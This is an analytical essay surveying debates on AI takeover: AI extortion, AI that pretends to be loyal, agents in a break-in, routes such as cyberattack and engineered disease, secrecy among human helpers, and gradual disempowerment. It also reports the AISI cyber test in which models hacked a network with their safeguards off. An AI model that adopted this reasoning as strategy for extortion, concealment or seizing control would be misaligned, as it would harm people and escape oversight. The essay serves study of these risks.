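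The small trades do less to prevent a takeover. An AI that seized control would no longer need anyone to trade with it, and control could be worth far more than everything it would earn by trading. Rights may also improve an AI's chances if it later decides to attack, because an AI that becomes rich legally can buy computing power and influence.

People may eventually have nothing to sell that AI systems would buy. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would still have a reason to leave human property alone, because taking it would weaken the property rights that protect their own wealth. This reason might restrain AI systems that distrust one another. But human societies have often protected their members' property while taking it from outsiders, and AI systems could do the same to humans.

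### How much could humans ask for?

*AGI and war* challenges the assumption that AI would lose much by going to war. Humans currently produce most of the world's economic value, so a conqueror who kills them destroys much of what he could have gained. Once machines do nearly all the work, killing humans no longer destroys much of that value. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, likewise warn that a conflict might be terrible for humans while AI systems lose little by their own standards.

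In the bargaining model, if AI has a 99% chance of winning a war and its losses from fighting would equal only 1% of what is at stake, it will accept no less than 98%. Both sides still prefer a deal to war, but humans can get at most 2%. Goldstein doesn't think the model applies at all once AI is vastly stronger than people, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

Barnett might not consider a small share a disaster, because 2% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold would still be 20 times the size of today's. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humans lose much of their relative wealth and influence without any great violence. Many AI risk researchers would still call it a catastrophe if humans could never regain control of their future. A "deal" can also include extortion. If an AI threatens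 to release a virus and people pay it not to, both sides are better off than if it had carried out the threat, but it can come back the next day and ask for more.

Nate Soares is more pessimistic. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argues that a sufficiently capable AI that was completely indifferent to people would not trade with them, because it could use the same matter to make better trading partners. People similarly kept far fewer horses once they had cars. Soares argues that even an AI with nothing to fear from people directly might have reason to attack them, because they could build another superintelligence that might be a real threat to it.

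Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the post. He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh that gain, and he thought nobody could be confident that an AI would lack such a preference. He still thought that billions of people would die in about half of AI takeovers.

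The most likely reason people would be killed after a takeover, in Christiano's view, was war between powerful AI systems. Leaving the Earth habitable might delay an AI by only about a month. That delay would hardly matter for an AI with no rivals, but it could decide a war between equals, so each side might seize resources that humans need to survive. Divisions among AI systems may give people allies against a takeover, but if Christiano is right, they could also lead to a war that kills people afterward.

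## By what routes could AI overpower people?

An AI system that prefers fighting to bargaining still needs a way to win. Researchers have suggested cyberattacks, engineered diseases, nuclear war, robots, persuasion and technology not yet invented. They disagree about which of these could work and whether someone who warns of a takeover has to name a route.

### Does anyone have to name a route?

People who think the argument doesn't need a specific route often use chess as a comparison. A beginner playing the best chess program can be sure of losing but can't predict how, because anyone who could predict the program's moves would play as well as it does. Barak, who finds the Sable story unrealistic, accepts a version of this point in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. Standard game theory assumes that both players know every move and can calculate without limit, but a much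 more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy and use moves that the opponent doesn't know exist.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over how AI companies develop the technology. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that Coxon puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. But Coxon wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

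Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, dismisses this. He told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that people can invent science-fiction plots forever if they don't have to show how to get from the idea to reality. Leaving the route unspecified also creates a practical problem, because a government can't defend against a route that nobody has described or tell whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

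The chess comparison is right that people can't predict a stronger player's moves, but it ignores the starting position. The best chess program would lose to a decent amateur if it started without most of its pieces, and nobody knows what resources a hostile AI would start with. Defenders can try to work out what any winning plan would need, such as computing power, materials, factories and people willing to help, and protect those things without having to guess the plan itself. They still can't rule out a plan that needs none of them.

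### Cyberattack

AI systems already work on computers, so a cyberattack is the route that depends least on human help. An AI would need to find software flaws, exploit them faster than people fix them, and keep control of the machines it breaks into. This alone would not give it control of humanity, but it could provide money, computing power and access to physical equipment.

The most prominent warning about this route is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), which argued that the industry should slow down. Amodei reasoned from the Hugging Face break-in that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In June,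 Amodei had predicted that biological risks might soon follow the cyber ones, with serious risks from autonomous AI not far behind.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses doomsday scenarios in general, rather than Amodei's forecast in particular. He told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, that the arguments "don't really hold water" and that AI companies like them partly because they help with recruiting. He may be right about the companies' motives, but those motives don't make the arguments false.

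Other security experts gave Sabin more specific objections. Numa Dhamani of iVerify pointed out that the internet consists of many networks and technologies, so it is unclear what taking it over would mean. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that AI agents face limits that ordinary botnets don't. A botnet costs little to run once its owner has hijacked the devices, but AI agents need a capable model and a lot of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut them off, and even if they use a model that anyone can download, somebody has to pay for the computing.

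Neither objection rules out enormous damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to affect the whole world. An AI could also steal computing power instead of paying for it, although many botnets are made up of hijacked home computers, which are poorly suited to running a large model.

### What the UK test found

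In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the best evidence so far on part of this dispute. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI did not plant a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

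AISI gave three OpenAI models a goal, which was to gain administrator control of the company's research systems, and no further help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

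However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows defence was off, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test both an outside and an inside starting point next time.

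Some conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. These models have also found flaws in real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had to find previously unknown flaws in software and hardware. It succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

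Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought the newest models could probably breach some British organisations by themselves, but cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. People could detect attacks by these models, but that helps only if they react in time. Haigh expected models with downloadable weights to reach the same level during 2027, and no provider could switch those off.

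The test's prices also give a rough idea of how strong Lee's leash is. At $168 each, breaking into 10,000 networks like this one would cost about $1.7 million, which is not a great obstacle. Keeping agents running would cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $11 an hour, so running a million copies around the clock would cost about $260 million a day, or $95 billion a year. Prices fall, and an AI that stole the computing power would not pay for it, but somebody would probably notice that much going missing. AISI's result therefore supports Amodei's claim that AI can break into networks cheaply and without human help, but it doesn't show that a swarm could hold the entire internet while its owners try to take it back.

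### Why defenders might gain more

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and many hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install updates and watch their networks. People also fall for tricks. If AI makes programming almost free, companies no longer have to choose between features and fixes, and even a small charity can have a virtual security team working day and night. In the longer term, AI could help prove mathematically that important programs do what they should. Barak's example of what is possible is the typesetting program TeX, which is nearly free of bugs. Its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed errors since.

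AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes similar uses of AI to strengthen systems, spot attacks and respond to them. A less optimistic commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that if both sides can find flaws with comparable tools, the advantage will depend on what humans can still add, such as rare skills or a helper inside the target.

Zero Energy gives some support to both sides of this argument. A model that can find a route missed by professional reviewers could also find it for the network's owner, who could close it before anyone attacked. But the owner has to run the model first and then act on what it finds. Haigh now wants organisations to update exposed systems within hours rather than days, and many are much slower than that. Barak and Amodei could also both be right, because Barak's forecast is about the long run and allows that attackers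 may adopt AI sooner, while Amodei was writing about the following year.

### The RAND study of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the most careful study of what AI would need for the deadlier routes. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat of human extinction, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and a scenario counted as extinction only if every human died.

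The team looked at three cases: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

It argued that nuclear weapons could not cause extinction, even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus warheads in the world. People live in too many places to target them all directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive. Hundreds of millions or billions might die, but some people would survive and could rebuild.

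The researchers found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 of 8.2 billion people, an attacker would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone they reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

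The third case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, whereas ordinary climate change would not kill everyone because people could move towards the poles. The team called this a true extinction threat. But the study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing it about. Making the gases would take a large chemical industry, and the AI would have to hide both the factories and the warming from everyone who monitors them.

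In all three cases, the researchers concluded that an AI would need to do four things to succeed. It must aim at extinction, since none of these outcomes could happen by accident. It must gain control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It must persuade people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough. And it must keep itself running once the people who maintain it are dead. The researchers also noted that an attacker could combine methods, so that each method had to achieve less.

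### Taking over without killing everyone

RAND's test was human extinction, a much stricter test than a takeover has to meet. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered within a day. The Dutch army was already losing, so the bombing wasn't the only cause of the surrender, but the case shows that defeat can take far fewer deaths than extinction.

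An AI that had already taken control would also have plenty of time, and would not need a pandemic to reach every remote village it governed. RAND's findings are therefore a good reason to doubt that a sudden attack would kill everybody, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a takeover would lead to extinction later. The study also considered only known dangers, so it would not be very reassuring to someone persuaded by the chess comparison.

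Several of the four requirements also apply to a takeover. An AI that rules people without killing them needs control of important physical systems and some way to get people's help. It doesn't need to be able to survive without people, because it can let the people who maintain it keep working.

### Who worries about disease and nuclear war?

Many researchers consider engineered disease the most dangerous of the known weapons, and it features in both the Sable scenario and *AI 2027*. Barak is less sure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage here than he is in computer security. An attacker needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the disease unnoticed, which helps explain why biological attacks are so rare when cyberattacks happen every day. But Barak thinks biological weapons depend more on knowledge, which AI can supply, than chemical or nuclear weapons do. Companies train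 their models to refuse dangerous requests, which he sees as a way to gain time for better defences. These include early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, improved protective equipment and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

To attack people with a disease, an AI could use the help of a terrorist group, or of laboratory workers who don't know what they are making. In RAND's disease scenario, as the Associated Press described it, people oversaw and carried out the attack. Without human help, an AI would need robots that can do general laboratory and delivery work.

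Nuclear war depends on people even more. RAND's report described three ways AI could lead to it. A government could build AI into its decisions about launching. An AI could deceive leaders with false political messages or false technical data about an incoming attack. Or it could break into the launch systems. The researchers thought strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing a launch, but that this could change if governments give AI a role.

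An AI that wanted to rule would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and chip factories it depends on, but it might use the threat of one. Researchers who worry about this route often worry that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without any AI seeking power. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could lead to very bad futures, describes how AI could speed up weapons development and make rival powers believe that whoever falls behind will lose everything. Automated systems might also miscalculate, or weaken the deterrence that has so far kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

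### Robots and the work people still do

An AI that overpowered people by any route would still need physical work done. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which depend on mines, power stations and chip factories. An AI that attacked before it could run these without people would kill the workers it relied on. RAND's researchers imagined an AI spreading a disease with drones, and expected that "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on" would almost certainly fail once enough people had died.

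Enough capable robots would remove this constraint, and the AI would not have to build them if people already had. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. This route partly overlaps with cyberattack, since an AI that can break into a manufacturer's update system would also gain control of its robots. RAND still expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

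Robots already do repetitive work in factories arranged for them. But keeping electricity and chip production going involves thousands of other jobs, many of them repairs in awkward places not designed for machines. Until robots can do most of those jobs, an AI that kills nearly everyone is likely to stop working soon afterwards. That protects people against early extinction, but much less against an AI that takes control and orders them to keep working. An AI could also use military drones to frighten or kill opponents, even if it couldn't run an economy.

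### Persuasion

An AI without robots can get people to act for it. RAND counted persuasion among its four requirements, and in Karnofsky's scenario, AI workers rely on human allies to rent buildings and sign contracts. The AI would not need superhuman charm, because it could hire people with stolen or honestly earned money.

A plan that relies on human helpers is hard to keep secret. Suppose each helper who knows the truth has a 1% chance of exposing it. With ten helpers, the chance that the plan stays secret is 0.99^10, or about 90%. With a hundred it falls to 37%, and with five hundred to less than 1%. An AI could avoid most of this risk by telling its helpers nothing, since people who believe they work for an ordinary company have nothing to report. Each task would then have to look innocent on its own, which is easier to arrange for renting servers than for seizing a government.

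### Technology nobody has yet

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expect a superintelligence to invent weapons or tools that people don't have. Their usual example is nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules that could in principle make almost anything, including copies of themselves. An AI with such machines would no longer need human workers or existing factories.

The AI would still need people to get started, though. Someone would have to mix the first chemicals or run the first machines, and the AI would have to know that its design worked. People who expect this route think a superintelligence could work out most of the design by reasoning and simulation, so that a few orders to ordinary laboratories would be enough. Sceptics expect many rounds of failed experiments, which would take time and give people a chance to notice. AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle the matter,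 because proofs don't require laboratory experiments. Vermeer's team left nanotechnology out and kept to threats whose physical limits it could calculate. This route is the hardest to assess, and how seriously people take it depends largely on how far they trust the chess comparison.

### Does attack or defence have the advantage?

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, and it can differ between routes of attack. Computer security may come to favour defenders, as Barak expects. Biology seems to favour attackers, because a new disease can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine.

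Defenders usually rely on several imperfect layers of protection, in the hope that each catches what the others miss. If three independent layers each stop 70% of attacks, only 0.3^3, or 2.7%, get through. But defenders have to block every route that is enough for a takeover, because an AI needs only one of them to work. If it can try five routes, each protected this well, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.973^5, or about 13%. If one of the five is poorly protected and works half the time, the chance rises to 55%, and a clever attacker would try that route first. Better computer security therefore isn't enough to make people safe, although it also helps against other routes that begin with a break-in.

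Which defences help most also depends on when the AI attacks. In the slow case, it attacks only once people depend on it, and by then it may be running the defences meant to stop it. Better vaccines and stronger networks help less in this case than finding out early that the AI's aims differ from ours.

The other case is a "blitz", in which an AI attacks during or soon after its development. It might be far better than people at hacking and about as good at planning. It starts with no factories or allies, so it has to exploit weaknesses in existing systems. It disrupts power, banking and communications, blackmails people, and tries to gain resources in the confusion.

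This would probably fail, so an AI that could safely wait would have little reason to try it. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it within months can't wait, and in Carlsmith's terms, cooperation is worth so little to it that even a small chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. An AI might also misjudge its chances, or pursue a goal short of world takeover and do great damage in the process. Strong networks and quick emergency responses would help most in this case, because the attacker has no backup plan.

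People would also have AI on their side. Barak argues that if intelligence grows with computing power, and well-intentioned users have much more of it than attackers, then defence could win in many areas if they use it wisely. The law makes this harder. A security company's AI may protect its clients' computers, but it generally can't break into a stranger's server to stop a hostile system there. Police can do more, but only within their own country and usually only after somebody has broken the law. An army that acts abroad risks starting a war. A hostile AI can ignore these limits, stealing money and hijacking servers in any country. But defenders have lawful access to money, workers and official help, and the public is more likely to believe them. Governments could also give them wider powers in advance, but a defensive AI with permission to enter any computer would itself be well placed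 to take over.

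## Could people lose control without being attacked?

Some researchers think people could lose control of the future without a cyberattack, an engineered disease, a robot army or any other attack. In this scenario, companies, governments and ordinary people would hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until humans had almost no influence left. If so, searching AI systems for hostile plans would not reveal the danger. Other researchers expect the attacker to be a human whom AI obeys, or expect so many things to go wrong together that nobody could name a single cause.

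### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of a slow loss of control. They think economies and governments serve people now partly because of elections and boycotts, but more because these institutions can't work without people. Pay for human work has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people get their money by doing work that somebody needs, and that money gives shops a reason to sell what people want.

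Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep many of them reasonably content. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy human believers.

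Once AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, institutions lose this reason to look after people, and those that hold back from using AI fall behind their competitors. Suppose a company with AI managers grows by 10% a year, while an equally large rival that keeps human managers grows by 5%. After 30 years, the first company is four times the size of the second. The rival's owners may still prefer a world that people run, but they control only a fifth of the two companies' combined business. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on countries that keep humans in charge of their armies and economic planning.

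Using one institution to fix another may only move the problem. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Early signs could also be falsely reassuring. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

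### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano described a related process in the first part of *What failure looks like*. AI is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, but many things people care about are hard to measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make people say they are satisfied than to improve their lives. As AI becomes more powerful, the measured results differ more and more from what people want. In his scenario, police departments end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers deceive them about what their money achieves.

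For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, so they leave that to AI, which also aims at something easy to measure. Christiano doubts that everyone would ever agree at one moment that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time. Some countries might try to stop, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

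The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a harsher story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't start to fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because companies run by people are too slow. Together they form what Critch calls a "production web". They sell goods so cheaply that regulators can't show they are harming anyone. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time people agree there is a problem, they depend on the factories too much to shut them down, and the factories are too well defended. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need, until humans die out.

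Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up and governments demanding detailed reports. The story still ends the same way, because countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and one may wander off for a while, but the group still gets there. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI may therefore not help much, so Critch also wants people to work on reducing the competition.

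Critch's variations show that the story doesn't depend on who automates first, but each one assumes that competition beats everything people try against it, so they don't show that the story is likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with the handover most likely in the 2030s. That is a personal judgement, and few researchers have put the risk of this scenario so high.

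### When the usurper is human

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government does too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, the army may overthrow it or let others do so. As a last resort, people can revolt. AI could remove all of these limits. An automated army would have no relatives among the protesters, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts.

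Barak worries about AI in government offices as much as AI in armies. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines a government using a data centre full of AI tax inspectors against its opponents. The AI inspectors would not leak the plan or resign, as human officials might. A usurper whose helpers are all machines could keep a plot secret much more easily than one who needs hundreds of people.

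Existing checks on government power may not be ready for AI. Barak notes that the laws were not written for systems that can identify people from anonymous data or make important decisions about millions of them. Courts and legislatures have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to restrain. He wants courts, legislatures and the press to have strong AI of their own. An AI inspector could be allowed to read far more secret files than any human, because its owners can erase its memory afterwards. Officials also could not hide wrongdoing from it among large numbers of documents.

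Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) distinguishes a coup from a slower concentration of power. In a coup, somebody sets out to take power. In the slower case, business owners and officials let markets take their course and end up with nearly all the power because nobody else's work is worth much. Davidson, who wrote the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, worries more about coups because they would leave power in even fewer hands.

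Barak doubts that a small group could keep nearly all the wealth in a working democracy, because most voters would be suffering and would make the government act. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments respect voters partly because they need them. Barak's argument therefore depends on elections still constraining governments that no longer need their voters.

### Misuse or misalignment?

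Ngo suggests that researchers drop the distinction between human misuse and AI misalignment, because it may be hard to tell from outside whether a general is using an AI to seize a country or the AI is using the general. As AI systems become more independent, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that instruction, events may unfold just as they would if the AI had thought of it.

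Ngo also argues that many of the same defences work against misaligned AI and against people who misuse AI. Tools that monitor what AI systems do can also monitor what their users ask for. A model that only pretends to be loyal and a model in which a saboteur has planted secret instructions both behave well until something triggers a change. Stopping one AI from talking another into bad behaviour is much like stopping a human from doing it.

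He thinks it matters more whether the group behind the AI is large or small. People who worry about terrorists making biological weapons often want to keep powerful models from the public. But armies have probably made most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have powerful AI whether or not the public does. Someone who worries mainly about armies might therefore want to release models widely, so that everyone else can use them for defence.

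It can still matter whether the general or the AI is in charge. If the AI obeys the general, arresting him may end the coup, but if the AI was using him, it can look for another general. Looking for Ngo's "misaligned coalitions", which try to grab power illegitimately, also misses part of the problem, because in Critch's story nobody needs to grab power and much of what the companies do is legal.

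### Would loyal AI warn its users?

Davidson doubts that all of humanity could drift into disaster if its AI systems were loyal and truthful. Only a few dozen people lead the most powerful countries and AI companies. Their AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose everything, which would give them good reason to make a deal. People without jobs could still own shares and have AI invest for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of this scenario either require misaligned AI or leave a few humans in control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment, though he calls his notes very rough.

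Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes almost the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks people will hand over control to AI by default, even if developers make it do what its users want, and that humans probably won't survive this for long.

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson by asking whom a government's AI would be loyal to. If it is loyal to the government as an institution, politicians may end up signing whatever it produces. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Kulveit compared the first case to the British monarchy, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name but the king no longer decides how to spend the money. Shareholders could lose control in the same way, since they depend on a state to enforce their property rights.

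Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power so gently. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up much of their remaining power without a fight because they had seen what happened to other kings. If AI followed that pattern, it would take some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't answer Kulveit's question about loyalty. Davidson replied that leaders would see the problem coming and change the AI's goals.

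Some leaders might not want to keep control. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who accepts a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it pleases afterwards. That leader needs no warning, because he knows what he is agreeing to. Others might ignore warnings that they are losing control, as leaders often ignore advice now.

Davidson also tried to imagine how the warnings could fail, and found the scenario more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them. Truthful AI embarrasses its makers by describing the harm their products do, so they stop selling it and eventually stop using it themselves. He still thought this unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and company staff would want honest answers for their own work.

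Davidson also doubts gradual disempowerment because the scenario works best if AI stays, for years, misaligned enough to let people down but not enough to plot against them. During that time, companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. If those systems are fairly well aligned, they should make AI better aligned. If they secretly sabotage the work, people are facing hostile AI after all. Alignment might also remain unsolved even with honest help, and he thinks the idea of gradual disempowerment is most useful in that case.

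A truthful warning would probably be enough if a few leaders learned from it that they would soon die and could prevent this by acting together. It would help much less with a loss of control that takes decades and that no country can avoid without falling behind its rivals.

### Is a comfortable loss of control a catastrophe?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs.

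People could get much richer while their influence shrank. Suppose a family reinvests 90% of what its investments earn and spends the rest, while an AI-run company with the same rate of return reinvests everything. By the time the company's wealth has grown 1,000-fold, the family's has grown about 500-fold (1,000^0.9), so the family's wealth relative to the company's has halved.

Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an enormous loss if it went far enough, because people could no longer decide what the economy was for. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence in the countries where they live, although their art and traditions are in some ways flourishing.

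Davidson objects to treating every case of handing a decision to AI as a loss. He points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI that truly served their interests could get them more of what they want. He thinks people may one day look as unfit to make big decisions as a ten-year-old does now. But a ten-year-old grows up and can then overrule the adults, whereas permanently disempowered humans could never overrule the AI, even if they later decided it had made a mistake.

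Evidence can't fully settle this, because people disagree about how much it matters who makes the decisions if everyone lives well. But it could help show whether the comfort would last. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run businesses will outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy booms. The family in the example is safe only as long as its wealth grows faster than the price of what it needs and a government protects its property, and people who had lost their influence could not ensure either.

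### Does the drift end in a takeover anyway?

Christiano thought people could lose control without being attacked, either in a crisis like the one in the second part of *What failure looks like* or more quietly. In the quieter ending, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The leaders try to respond, but every response depends on other automated systems that ignore them too. In one version of Critch's production web scenario, governments could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and all the people who depend on them.

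These endings resemble the slow takeover scenarios, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if no AI system planned it. In that case, there would be no hidden goals for tests to find.

### Resistance and the "hot mess"

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios are implausible because hardly anyone in them fights back. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing many ways in which the loss of control speeds up but none in which people slow it down. People act on what they expect, as when customers ruin a bank by withdrawing their money because they wrongly believe it is failing. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore be enough to cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists.

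The criticism is partly fair. Christiano and Critch both mention people who resist, but dismiss them quickly, saying that countries that hold back fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues explain why protest might stop working, but say less about what people would do before then. Resistance could also go wrong, and Barak thinks a chaotic struggle over AI may itself be the disaster.

Barak guesses that if AI turns out very badly, the most likely reason will be a combination of problems, which he calls the "hot mess". He compares this to the First World War, which grew into a four-year global conflict that no country involved had intended.

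In Barak's example, people blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it. Fewer data centres get built, so companies keep their scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and bans the public release of new models, leaving the best AI to developers and the security services. Rumours spread about what these secret systems can do. China starts a secret programme of its own, and each side becomes more afraid of the other. Finally, one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. A few AI systems misbehave during these events, but the scenario doesn't require any of them to seek power.

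Barak expects things to go well overall, and the hot mess is his guess at the most likely way they could go badly. It ranks first partly because it is so broad. He describes it as a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above", and the undefined "other" also had the highest median in the 2020 survey of researchers. Such a broad category can be very likely without helping anyone predict what will happen. The useful part of the idea is that problems which are survivable separately can make one another worse. In Barak's example, the terrorist attack does limited damage, but the panic after it helps start an arms race.

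## Would people notice the danger and respond in time?

In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, people notice a danger and react so badly that they help cause the disaster. Other researchers expect people to get no warning, to get used to warnings, or to get scared and stop in time. Each of these forecasts about people also depends on how a dangerous AI would behave before it is strong enough to win.

### Rival forecasts of human behaviour

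Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't expect a superintelligence to give any warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second. They also doubt that weaker systems will do steadily growing harm, with an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence destroying a tenth of the planet.

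This forecast assumes that an AI's judgement improves at least as fast as its ability to do damage. If an AI became very good at hacking while it was still bad at predicting whether people would catch it, it would probably give itself away. The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the no-warning assumption now looks weaker, partly because AI's abilities have turned out to be so uneven. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that view, since the agents were skilled hackers who left a long trail. But they weren't trying to take over, so their carelessness is weak evidence of how an AI attempting a takeover would behave.

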